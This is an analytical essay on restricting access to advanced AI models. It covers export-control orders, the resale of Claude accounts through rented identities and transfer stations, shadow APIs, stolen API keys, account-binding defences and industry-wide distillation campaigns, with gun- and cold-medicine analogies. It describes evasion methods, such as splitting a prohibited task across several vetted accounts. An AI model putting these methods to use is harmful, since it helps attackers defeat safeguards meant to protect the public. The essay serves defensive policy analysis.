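Commerce's authority to issue the order is doubtful. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had this authority.

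Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the American rule on "deemed exports", which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. People who use Fable never see its weights or code, so it's hard to say that Anthropic has released them. The government's best reply would be that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. But the deemed export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled people can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't count as a release of the source code, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't count as a release either.

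An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Whatever the courts decide, other developers have reason to take the government's power seriously. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for releasing new models. On the day Mythos returned, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to a small group of partners at the government's request. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

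#### Did an uncheckable criterion cause the shutdown?

The episode suggests that if nobody can check a criterion, the only way to comply is to exclude everyone. Anthropic had little chance of sorting its users that Friday evening. It already checked some users' identities, but it accepted driving licences, which many foreigners hold. Passports wouldn't have been enough either, because the export rules don't count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. An Indian engineer with a green card could use Fable, while her Indian colleague on a temporary visa could not. Location data wouldn't have distinguished the two, since they might share an office.

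More surprisingly, Anthropic also had to cut off access to Mythos, even though only a small number of partners had it and Anthropic knew who they were. This was probably because it had vetted the organisations but not the citizenship of everyone who worked for them, so its careful vetting didn't help when the government suddenly asked about citizenship.

Employers can check whether their staff are US persons, and American defence contractors do so routinely because export rules require it. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could have asked its Mythos partners to do the same and kept the model running for those that agreed. It shut the model down because it couldn't check the criterion by the deadline and faced severe penalties for admitting the wrong person. When Commerce wanted Mythos back in use, it switched to a list of organisations, which Anthropic could apply quickly, and stopped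 asking about their employees' nationality.

A developer with a vetted tier can prepare for such an order. When it admits an organisation, it could ask whether the organisation can limit the model to US persons, or to staff in particular countries, and how long that would take. Organisations that could apply the limit within a day might then keep their access while the rest waited. The developer would be relying on the customer's word, much as an exporter relies on an end-user statement, so it should ask to see how the customer would enforce the limit. To do the same for a public model like Fable, the developer would have to collect proof of citizenship or residence from hundreds of millions of people in advance, which would be a heavy burden given that the order may never come.

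## Keeping an account with the person who was admitted

Even if the check at admission is perfect, the owner of an account might later sell it, rent it out, share it with a colleague or have her password stolen. If 1% of accounts pass to someone else each month and the developer doesn't notice, about 11% will be in the wrong hands after a year.

Theft and willing transfer need different remedies because the owner behaves differently. A security researcher whose login has been stolen wants it back, so she will report strange activity, change her password and put up with extra security. A researcher who rents out her login will approve the renter's laptop, show her face to the camera whenever the developer asks and report nothing. Defences that rely on the owner's help therefore work only against theft. To deal with willing transfer, the developer has to detect it without her help or make sure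 she would lose more than she gains from it.

### The trade in rented and resold accounts

The best-documented trade is in access to Claude from China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026), an investigation for the website Lawfare, describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to American models. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. The count is less certain than it looks, because The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* attributes the same figure, six of roughly 30 tenants, to one occupant of the building.

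Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, explains how the business works. Customers set their software to send requests to a "transfer station", a server outside China that passes them to Anthropic as its own and returns the replies. Other businesses supply the station with accounts, phone numbers and people willing to pass identity checks. Most participants handle only one or two links of this chain. When Anthropic suspends a station, the account sellers and customers remain, so somebody else can soon open another.

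DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Qian describes a much wider range of customers, made up of professors, students, developers and hobbyists. Nobody knows how many there are. Qian hints that they may explain why Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, but Singapore would probably rank highly anyway because it is a small, rich city full of technology companies.

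Resellers' customers typically pay 70–90% less than the official price. Sharing partly explains the discount. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* says resellers spread the unused capacity of one subscription among dozens of customers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, summarises another investigation that found resellers abusing free trials and sometimes using stolen credit cards. IBTimes UK says nobody has established how common the stolen cards are.

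The people who lend their names to these accounts earn very little. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed a 24-year-old who opened an account and bought a subscription with an email address and card that brokers gave her. She earned about $1 and never learned who would use the account. A university student recruited about 20 others. For each job they completed, the student kept a little over $1 and the recruits got less than $2. Some brokers already had a network of willing people because they had arranged the same checks for customers of cryptocurrency exchanges.

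On 8 November, an Indonesian publication counted 28 listings from 16 sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks. The cheapest cost about $10, and another shop charged $20. These offers suggest a rough price for help with document and selfie checks, which the University of Cambridge's index of fake-account prices doesn't cover. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has up to $30,000, could easily afford it.

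A listing doesn't prove that the seller can deliver, however. One seller warned that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after it passed the check, and that the buyer would get no refund. Cheng spoke to an AI researcher who paid about $190 for an account and found that someone had already changed the password. Another customer, the founder of an image-generation company, had lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. For a while he bought a replacement each time, but he now says he might spend the money on Google's Gemini instead. Bans evidently cost buyers money, but a misuser who moves to another developer is still a safety problem.

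None of these reports describes the sale of a vetted account. The customers mostly want cheap help with programming, and a villager with no record in security should fail the other admission criteria for a tier like Daybreak. A reseller would have to recruit a security professional and pay them much more than a dollar. But the reports show that a real face and a real passport are easy to rent, so a developer shouldn't rely on checks of either to keep a vetted account with its owner.

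Renting accounts also makes misuse hard to trace. If someone misuses an account that a student in Indonesia verified, the developer's records identify the student, who may know only the brokers' screen names.

### Whether resellers deliver the restricted model

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what some of these resellers actually sell. The researchers, mainly from CISPA, a German centre for security research, studied "shadow APIs", their term for services that resell access to a model, get around its regional restrictions and don't disclose where they get that access.

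To find the services, they started with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024 and identified 92 projects whose published code called a language model through an API. Of those, 21 used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the same API addresses, and repeated the process until they found no new services. In total, they found 17 services and 187 research papers that relied on them.

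Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Eleven services used open-source software for redistributing model access. Willison points out that the main such programs are legitimate products for spreading requests across several credentials, so finding one on a customer's server doesn't prove that the customer is a reseller. Four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing.

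They then audited three popular services between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each. This gave 24 endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests for a particular model. Their main tool sends each endpoint a set of carefully chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. The answers work as a fingerprint because models differ in phrasing and in which questions they get right.

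Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers looked more like those of some other model. At two of the three services, customers who paid for OpenAI's GPT-5 apparently got GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. One of those services charged the full official price of GPT-5. Such a sale doesn't weaken an access restriction, because the buyer never reaches the restricted model. Counting advertisements for shadow APIs would therefore overstate how much restricted access is leaking.

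But most of the restricted access the resellers sold appears to be real. Of the 18 endpoints sold as OpenAI or Google models, 15 matched some model from the right company. In the other three, a downloadable model stood in for an American one. Four more of the 11 failures involved models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models people in China can use directly. In the last four, the answers matched a different model from the same American company, and sometimes a better one. One service that sold GPT-5-mini seems to have supplied GPT-5.

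When Zhang and colleagues tested the fingerprinting method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones and missed 5% of substitutions. At those rates, about one of the 24 results is probably wrong. A larger limitation is that the results cover only three services, chosen partly for their popularity, so they don't show how the other 14 behave, let alone the many resellers that no academic has cited.

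A reseller may also supply the right model in a weakened form. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 84% through Google to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning to save money. Attempts to get harmful answers from it were also less successful through the resellers. A developer can't rely on this weakening to prevent misuse, because an attacker who gets poor answers can try another seller.

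More expensive endpoints did not perform detectably closer to the official one, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest relationship between price and performance. If buyers can't tell good resellers from bad ones, some will give up and others will stick with a seller they trust. A patient, well-funded attacker would probably do the latter.

### When somebody steals the access

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content with Azure OpenAI, its service for businesses that use OpenAI's models. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, like a password, and anyone with a copy can use it. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia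 that December.

According to the complaint, the group used the keys with its own software to get past Microsoft's safeguards. It also resold the access to other malicious actors, teiss reports. Resold access may therefore be stolen, and the buyer may not know whether the account's owner agreed to the sale.

Microsoft later named four of the ten defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits*. The claims against them are allegations in a civil case. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the lawsuit soon led suspected members of the group to write to the company's lawyers and blame each other. Others discussed the lawyers online and claimed to have the lawyers' personal details. Legal action can evidently unsettle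 a group like this, but a court in Virginia will struggle to collect damages from a defendant in Iran.

Better vetting would not have helped the customers in this case, who were real, paying businesses that had failed to keep their keys secret. They had good reason to cancel the keys once they were told, so a developer that sees odd activity on an account should first ask the owner about it. An owner who recognises none of the requests has probably had her key stolen, while one who defends requests that don't fit her work may be lending out her access.

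### Binding an account to its owner

Developers have several ways to keep an account with its owner, and each leaves something open:

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Remote theft of a login | An owner who lends the key or relays requests |
| Approved network addresses | Use of a stolen API key from elsewhere | Requests relayed through an approved network |
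| Repeated selfie checks | Use of an account whose owner has gone | An owner who is on call for the user |
| Device signals | Use from unfamiliar or infected machines | The owner's own machine, operated for someone else |
| Contract penalties | Transfer by owners with a lot to lose | Owners with little to lose, or out of reach |

#### Hardware keys

A hardware security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When its owner registers it with a website, the device creates a secret that never leaves it and gives the website a matching public code. At each login, the website sends a new challenge, and the owner touches the device to sign it with the secret. The signature works only for the real website, so a thief who lures the owner to a fake login page gets no signature he can reuse.

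OpenAI requires such a key for individuals in Daybreak. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline for existing members as 1 September 2026, but OpenAI's later help page gives 1 October. A passkey (a login secret that replaces a password) doesn't count if it is saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. When a member adds a key, the key must send signed information about its model so that OpenAI can reject keys that don't meet its standard.

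OpenAI has also made it harder to take over an account by falsely claiming to have lost access to it. Its support staff can't reset a member's password or change her login methods. If she can no longer log in, she needs a recovery key she saved earlier, and then has to wait 48 hours. The delay presumably gives the real owner time to notice if someone else started the recovery. A member who loses Daybreak approval because she no longer meets the security requirements must verify her identity again and reapply, and approval isn't guaranteed.

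OpenAI, however, lets members keep other passkeys for signing in, and if one of those is in a password manager that copies it between devices, the account may be only as safe as the password manager. Even a hardware key protects only the login, so malicious software on the owner's computer may be able to take over once she has logged in. Gartner's Avivah Litan saw a similar weakness in OpenAI's check of organisations.

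The rule for individuals doesn't extend to organisations, which OpenAI admits through a separate process. Enterprise-managed accounts can't use the security setting that individuals must turn on. Daybreak Red, where the models refuse least, is almost entirely for organisations, so its security depends heavily on how each customer manages its own logins. A developer could require customers to use hardware keys in their own systems and ask for evidence that they do.

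A hardware key cannot stop its owner from relaying other people's requests. She can log in properly, touch her key and type in a question that someone else sent her, or run a program that does this all day. The key shows that her device was there when she logged in, but not whose questions she is asking.

#### Approved network addresses

Programs usually send requests when nobody is there to touch a security key, so API access needs other protection. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber customers to connect from approved internet addresses, so a thief could not use a stolen API key from anywhere else. If Microsoft's customers had been under such a rule, the thieves would have needed to break into their networks as well as find their API keys.

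OpenAI also limits the reduced refusals to keys from projects with Daybreak enabled, and an account's default project isn't eligible. If an employee accidentally publishes a key from any other project, whoever finds it still faces the ordinary safeguards.

Lists of approved network addresses work much better for a security firm with an office and fixed servers than for a freelancer who works from hotels. They also can't show where a request began, because if a customer runs a relay on an approved server, every request sent through it will pass the check.

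#### Repeated selfie checks

Asking for another selfie works well against an outright sale, because the buyer's face won't match and the seller may no longer be available to help. It works less well against rental, because the owner may still be available to take the selfie. One seller told customers that both they and the person who registered the account could use it, which implies that the owner can still be reached.

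The same seller's shop charged $180 a month for Claude's Max plan and a single fee of $20 for identity verification. If Anthropic repeated the check every month and the shop charged $20 each time, the customer would pay $200 instead of $180, which would deter few customers. An unannounced check with a one-hour deadline would be a greater obstacle, since a broker with 100 accounts would need 100 people to be available within the hour. But many honest users would fail it too, because they were asleep, travelling or in meetings.

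A developer can avoid much of this trouble by asking for a selfie when something changes, such as a login from a new device or the addition of a new hardware key. It should compare the selfie with the image taken at admission, because a fresh check against whatever document the user presents would let someone who bought the account pass with his own. The comparison requires the developer or its supplier to keep a face image for as long as the account lasts, which is a real loss of privacy for users.

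#### Device signals

Software on a user's machine can send details that help a developer recognise the machine. Biometric Update lists "device health" among the signals that OpenAI considers for trusted access. Such signals can show whether a login comes from a familiar laptop with up-to-date security software or from a machine the account's owner has never used before.

They can also provoke a backlash. Wright (2026), in *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier*, reports complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, appeared to covertly flag users with Chinese connections, using signs such as their time zone and proxy addresses. One critic called it spyware and warned, "Today it's a timezone check." A time zone is weak evidence in any case, because a reseller's customer and an American engineer visiting Shanghai can have the same one, and people can change it once they know it matters.

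Some signals may need to stay secret, but a vetted tier needs less secrecy than a public product because its users have applied for special access and can agree to device checks as a condition. A developer that explains what it collects would lose some of the element of surprise, but it would keep the trust of the security researchers it wants to admit, who are unusually likely to discover a hidden check.

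Even a perfect device check would not have caught the North Korean workers' laptop farms, because the farms used laptops that the employers had issued.

#### Contract penalties

The official terms for model APIs forbid people to resell their keys, as Zhang and colleagues note. Whether that deters an owner depends on what she would lose. She comes out ahead, on average, if

payment > chance of being caught × loss if caught

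Suppose a freelance penetration tester would lose $20,000 of work if she were expelled from a vetted tier. If the developer catches one in ten people who rent out their access, her expected loss from renting out hers is $2,000. An offer of $500 isn't worth the risk, but $3,000 might be. The Indonesian recruits had almost nothing to lose, because they had never wanted the accounts, so a payment of $1 was enough.

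Penalties should therefore work much better in a vetted tier than on the open market, if the developer admits people who value their access and catches a reasonable share of those who abuse it. A developer could make expulsion a heavier penalty by telling employers when it expels one of their staff, or by agreeing with other developers to share the names of people who have sold access. Both measures would need a proper appeals process, because a mistake could end someone's career.

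Developers can also reduce people's reasons for sharing accounts. A tester may lend her login to a colleague because his application will take three weeks, and admitting colleagues faster would remove that reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest academic pricing, sponsored research access and collaborations in which co-authors in permitted countries run the queries. These measures would not stop criminals, but fewer honest people would use resellers, so the remaining reseller traffic would be more suspicious.

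### Signs that an account has changed hands

A provider can't see who is sitting at the keyboard, but transfers often leave traces in the records it already keeps:

- The account is active in two distant places at once, or moves between them faster than anyone could travel.
- A new device takes over soon after an identity check, and the owner's old one disappears.
- Use goes from a few hours a day to nearly all day, or stays close to the account's limit.
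- Requests cover many unrelated projects, in several languages and writing styles.
- The work no longer resembles the project that the owner declared.
- The owner's login methods, email address and payment details all change within a short time.

Each of these signs has innocent explanations. Someone using a virtual private network can appear to jump between continents, and a programming agent may work all night while its owner sleeps. A team responding to a break-in might take on new systems, longer hours and unfamiliar tasks in a single day, when losing access would do the most harm. It makes sense to look for several signs together and to start with a mild response, such as returning the account to ordinary safeguards and asking for a new selfie, before considering a ban.

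Developers can also pose as customers, buy access from a reseller, send a distinctive question and search their own logs for it. If the question turns up, they have found one of the accounts behind the service. If it doesn't, the reseller may be selling a different model. This gives much firmer evidence than a fingerprint, since the developer can see whether the request arrived.

These measures work best against resellers with many customers, because dozens of strangers sharing an account produce an unusual pattern of use. An admitted penetration tester who asks the model five questions for a friend leaves almost nothing unusual to detect, and five answers may be enough for a skilled attacker. When a developer tests its monitoring by having admitted users lend out their accounts, it should include some borrowers who ask only a handful of questions, all close to the owner's usual work. If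 the monitoring misses most of these borrowers, the developer should assume in its safety case that small-scale relaying will go unnoticed, and rely on the owners' honesty or on what the model refuses to do even for them.

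## Stopping one actor from working through many people or accounts

An attacker who can't safely get enough from a model through one borrowed account can recruit more people. Each recruit can pass the checks and keep to a normal level of activity, while the attacker combines their results. Sellers of guns and cold medicine have had this problem for decades, and researchers have measured how well some restrictions on these sales worked.

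In a straw purchase, an eligible person buys something for someone who is ineligible or wants to stay hidden. In smurfing, people split a purchase or transaction among many buyers or accounts to keep each part under a limit, as some bank customers do so that their deposits are not reported. One straw buyer is enough to get around a rule about who may buy, but getting around a limit on how much each person may buy takes several people, and more if the limit is lower.

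### A limit on handgun purchases

A convicted felon in the United States can't lawfully buy a gun, but a friend with a clean record can buy one from a dealer by claiming it is for herself, then hand it over. Her false statement is a crime. Better identity checks wouldn't help, because she is using her own, genuine papers.

The latest federal figures come from *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*, which covers 9,708 trafficking investigations that ATF, the US firearms agency, opened between 2017 and 2021. Straw buyers appeared in 3,305 cases, or 39.5% of those in which agents identified how the guns were trafficked. These cases were mostly small, averaging about 11 guns each. Of the traffickers for whom agents reported a background, 37% had no known criminal activity.

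Straw buyers don't necessarily supply 39.5% of the guns used in crimes. A straw purchase leaves a dealer's record with the buyer's name on it, so agents may find these cases more easily than private sales.

In 1993 Virginia limited each buyer to one handgun a month. Before then, according to The Virginian-Pilot, people could buy as many as they liked from licensed dealers, and the state was becoming known as a major supplier of illegal guns to the Northeast. A trafficker who used to send one straw buyer for 20 handguns now had to find 20 buyers, wait 20 months or shop in another state.

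Weil and Knox, in *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms* (1996), measured what happened next. They took 14,606 guns that police had recovered in criminal investigations and traced to Virginia or another southeastern state. They then compared the guns bought before the law took effect with those bought afterwards:

| Where police recovered the gun | Traced to Virginia, bought before the law | Traced to Virginia, bought after the law | Odds ratio |
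|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the US | 27% | 19% | 0.64 |
| Five northeastern states | 34.8% | 15.5% | 0.34 |

An odds ratio of 0.34 means the odds that a gun came from Virginia, rather than from elsewhere in the Southeast, fell by about two-thirds. This comparison is useful because a general decline in trafficking would have affected the other southeastern states too.

But the figures would be the same if traffickers had bought just as many guns in Georgia instead. The study is good evidence that the limit made Virginia a less convenient place to buy guns in bulk, but much weaker evidence that fewer guns reached New York. The limit also applied only to dealers, not to the secondary market, where 30–40% of American gun transactions take place according to a 1990s estimate cited by the National Academies.

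Weil and Knox worked for the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, which campaigned for gun control. An official of the National Rifle Association, which had lobbied against the law, called their findings "bogus", according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Study Shows State Law Is Disruptive to Gun-Trafficking* (1995).

### Tracking sales of cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that people also use to make methamphetamine. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), American police reported finding methamphetamine laboratories, their equipment or their waste more than 24,000 times in 2004. States began restricting sales that year. A federal law passed in 2006 then limited each customer to 3.6 g a day and 9 g a month. Sellers have to keep the medicine out of customers' reach, check identification and log every sale. States can set stricter limits, such as Mississippi's 7.2 g in any 30 days,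 according to the Mississippi Board of Pharmacy (2025).

With paper logs, a customer could buy 9 g at one pharmacy and another 9 g down the road, because neither pharmacist could see the other's records. Many states therefore adopted electronic tracking, which works as follows:

1. The pharmacist enters the customer's details and the amount.
2. The system adds up earlier purchases under the same identification at all participating shops, including those in other states.
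3. If the sale would exceed the limit, the system tells the pharmacist to refuse it. The pharmacist can override the refusal in an emergency, such as a threat of violence.
4. Police can search the records and ask for an alert whenever a particular person buys the medicine.

The main system is the National Precursor Log Exchange, or NPLEx. In 2011 it covered 11 states, where it recorded about 15.5 million purchases and blocked 435,000 more. Equifax, its vendor, says 38 states now use it to comply with their laws.

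The system adds up purchases by identification document, so it can't detect when several customers are buying for the same person. Someone who needs 100 g in a month could get it through 12 buyers at 9 g each. Mississippi's limit is a fifth lower, which would raise the number of buyers needed only to 14. Recruits can make a large profit, since GAO reports that smurfs could sell a box that cost $7 or less for $30 to $100.

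GAO looked at the three states that had tracked sales electronically for longest:

| State | Tracking began | Lab incidents, 2004 | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

Incidents fell after the first sales restrictions, then rose again despite the tracking. GAO attributes the rise partly to smurfing and partly to a new production method that suited small batches and needed less pseudoephedrine. Tracking clearly didn't keep the number of laboratories down, though there might have been even more without it.

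One ring in Tennessee shows how little the system could do against a group. At least eight people used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 g, and the system blocked only one of their purchases, of 2.4 g. Police discovered the ring through a routine traffic stop. Under the federal limit of 9 g a month each, eight people using their own names could have bought 648 g in that time, so the false IDs may have done more to hide the buyers' identities than to get around the limit.

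Blocking sales also had the unexpected drawback of making suspects harder to find. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that let people exceed the limit and then reported them. Officials there told GAO that these purchases had given them grounds for an arrest or a search warrant. Once the new system refused the extra sale, there was no offence to investigate.

### Requiring a prescription instead

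Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in 2006, and Mississippi did so in 2010. GAO found that Oregon's rule was associated with a fall of more than 90% in the rate of lab incidents, after adjusting for other factors. But incidents in Oregon had already fallen by nearly 63% between 2004 and 2005. In neighbouring Washington, which didn't require prescriptions, incidents fell by 94% between 2005 and 2011. Oregon's Cascade Policy Institute argued from similar figures in a study that the policy didn't work, according to the magazine Reason. GAO acknowledges that the findings of two other studies conflict with its own and thinks differences in method probably explain this.

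Mississippi is a better test, because its rule came years after the federal limits, when the state still had many small laboratories. In *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) estimated what would have happened without the rule by building a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average of other places chosen to resemble the state before the change. In the two years after the change, police seized 766 small laboratories in the real Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 estimated for the synthetic one. When the researchers pretended that each of the other places had introduced the rule, none showed as large an effect.

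Kentucky and Tennessee made up nearly half of the synthetic state, and both already tracked sales electronically. The study therefore comes close to comparing requiring prescriptions with tracking sales, and requiring prescriptions did much better. But the study relies on the number of laboratories that police found, which would also fall if police in Mississippi searched less.

The rule had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine. About 80% of the American supply came from Mexico, so users could still get it easily. The Commercial Dispatch's *Some citizens, pharmacists have reservations about over-the-counter pseudoephedrine* (2022) reports that methamphetamine use rose in Mississippi while the rule was in force, although there were fewer laboratories. Mississippi returned to over-the-counter sales in January 2022. Oregon's legislature also ended its rule, according to the television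 station KOIN, after the bill's sponsor argued that people shouldn't need a prescription for a common cold medicine.

### What made the limits bite

A limit on each buyer does little unless sellers share a register, since a customer can start again at the next shop. The register also has to cover every seller the customer can reach. After Mississippi began requiring prescriptions for pseudoephedrine, people with Mississippi IDs made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states that used NPLEx, a shared register. Some of those customers surely just had colds, but police found that groups who split their purchases among many buyers were also crossing the border. Arkansas and Alabama later changed their laws so that Mississippi residents needed a prescription there too. Virginia's gun law had the same gap, because it didn't bind dealers in neighbouring states.

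Even with a shared register, smurfing stays cheap if each extra person is cheap. The total cost to the organiser is roughly

cost = number of people × cost of each person

A lower purchase limit increases the number of people a laboratory must recruit, but it affects every honest customer. A prescription requirement makes each person harder to recruit. Oregon and Mississippi required prescriptions but did not limit how much pseudoephedrine a doctor could prescribe, so in principle one patient with a careless doctor could have supplied a laboratory. Even so, officials in both states told GAO that they knew of no laboratory supplied through forged prescriptions, improper prescribing or visits to several doctors. Presumably it is much harder to recruit 12 people who must each convince a doctor than 12 who only have to buy a box.

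Punishing the go-betweens should also make each of them more expensive to hire, because people want more money to take a bigger risk. The evidence for this is weaker, since none of these studies isolates the effect of punishment. ATF recommended charging 1,073 people with giving false information to a dealer, roughly one for every three cases that involved straw buyers, so a straw buyer might reasonably conclude that the risk was modest.

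Dealers have more to lose, since they depend on a licence. Corrupt dealers appeared in almost 9% of the trafficking cases in a 2000 ATF report but in less than 2% of the later cases. ATF suggests that prosecutions may have deterred some dealers, but also mentions better screening, regulation and business practices as possible reasons.

Punishment works better when catching one person exposes the rest. If each recruit has a 5% chance of getting caught, and these chances are independent, the chance that police catch at least one of 12 is

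1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

That figure should worry the organiser only if the recruit can identify him. The Indonesians who opened Claude accounts for brokers knew only a screen name.

### Three campaigns to copy Claude

The largest published case of this kind in AI is the alleged distillation of Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using these accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

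That averages about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month it would be about 22 a day, which many programmers exceed. A per-account limit low enough to stop the copying would therefore also have stopped a lot of ordinary work.

The average hides large differences between the companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive requests to suit censorship |
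| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic attributes "hundreds" of accounts to Moonshot. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and some should have looked unusual on their own. But Moonshot used several types of account, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation.

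The companies reached Claude through resellers like those behind the trade in rented accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Banning a single account removed at most 0.005% of the network's capacity, and the reseller soon replaced the account.

#### How Anthropic found them

Anthropic looked for connections between accounts and found that DeepSeek's shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent requests at coordinated times. The requests also followed a pattern. In Anthropic's example, hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. A single prompt of this kind would not have raised concern.

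Anthropic used network addresses and the technical details attached to each request to work out who was responsible. It says some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

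These figures and attributions are Anthropic's own. It says it has "high confidence" in them, but it hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the number of accounts or the link to each company. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for controls on chip exports to China. The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, reported the accusations without a reply from any of the three. It added that Google had recently disclosed similar attempts to copy its Gemini model's reasoning, involving more than 100,000 prompts.

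#### What this means for a vetted tier

A network like this depends on cheap accounts. The cheapest advertised help with Claude's identity check costs $10, so 24,000 accounts would cost $240,000, which an AI company could easily afford. If each account instead required paying a real security professional $3,000 for the use of her identity, the total would be $72 million. In a tier with a few thousand members, 20,000 fraudulent ones would also be easy to notice. Good vetting should therefore work well against copying on this scale.

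Special programmes need good checks on applicants because they attract this kind of fraud. Anthropic says fraudsters most often got their accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and that it has strengthened verification for all of them. A fraudster who poses as a security researcher may face a friendlier reviewer than one who opens an ordinary account, especially if the developer wants the programme to grow.

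Anthropic's methods for detecting large networks would be much less effective against a small group. A group that splits an attack on a hospital's computers into 12 harmless-looking questions needs only a few accounts and sends each question once, so there are no repeated prompts to notice. Each member can pay with their own card to avoid shared payment methods. The developer might still see that several accounts had asked about the same unusual software in the same week, but a team of honest defenders might also ask about it after someone announced a new vulnerability.

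A developer should therefore test for both kinds of evasion. It could have one group of testers run hundreds of accounts at high volume, then have another group divide one prohibited task among five admitted users. Success in the first test is only weak evidence of success in the second.

### What developers could share

Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. These might include network addresses, payment patterns and typical prompts. Sharing them lets other companies use what one has discovered, and the confirmation from industry partners suggests that sharing can also strengthen an attribution. Companies have to share indicators quickly, because a group that can redirect half its traffic within a day can probably change its network addresses too.

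Sharing indicators helps developers find operations that at least one of them has noticed. It doesn't stop a person banned by one developer from applying to another under the same name, unless the developers also share identities. A shared list of people who had sold or misused access would prevent this and also deter go-betweens.

The closest equivalent to NPLEx would be a register of everyone admitted to a vetted tier at any participating developer. When someone applied, the developer would learn whether the same identity document had already been used elsewhere, and under what name. The register would be far smaller than one covering every chatbot user, and the people in it would have agreed to checks in return for special access. Extending it to all users would be a huge intrusion on privacy for little benefit.

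Developers could check whether they have applicants in common without sharing copies of their passports. Each developer could convert its applicants' passport numbers into codes, called hashes, and look for matches with the other developers' codes. Ordinary hashing wouldn't keep the numbers secret, because there are few enough possible passport numbers for a computer to hash them all and find the one that matches a given code. An independent body could prevent this by holding a secret key needed to compute the codes and limiting how many searches each developer makes.

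Even a well-run register would have the weaknesses of NPLEx. It would detect a document used twice, but not a dozen people with genuine documents working for the same organiser. False IDs would put misleading entries in it, as they did in the records of pseudoephedrine sales, and prosecutors came to prefer eyewitness evidence to those records. Attackers could also avoid the register by using a developer outside the scheme or an open-weight model good enough for their purpose, just as pseudoephedrine buyers could go to a pharmacy across the state line.

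The register also wouldn't show what people had asked for. Suppose an admitted penetration tester uses one company's model to find a flaw, another's to write the exploit and a third's to plan how to avoid detection. The register would show three approved accounts, which is normal for someone in her job. To recognise the plan, the AI companies would have to compare the content of her requests. I doubt many honest security firms would accept routine comparisons, since their requests may describe unpatched weaknesses in their clients' systems. The AI companies could compare requests only when at least one of them already had good evidence of misuse.

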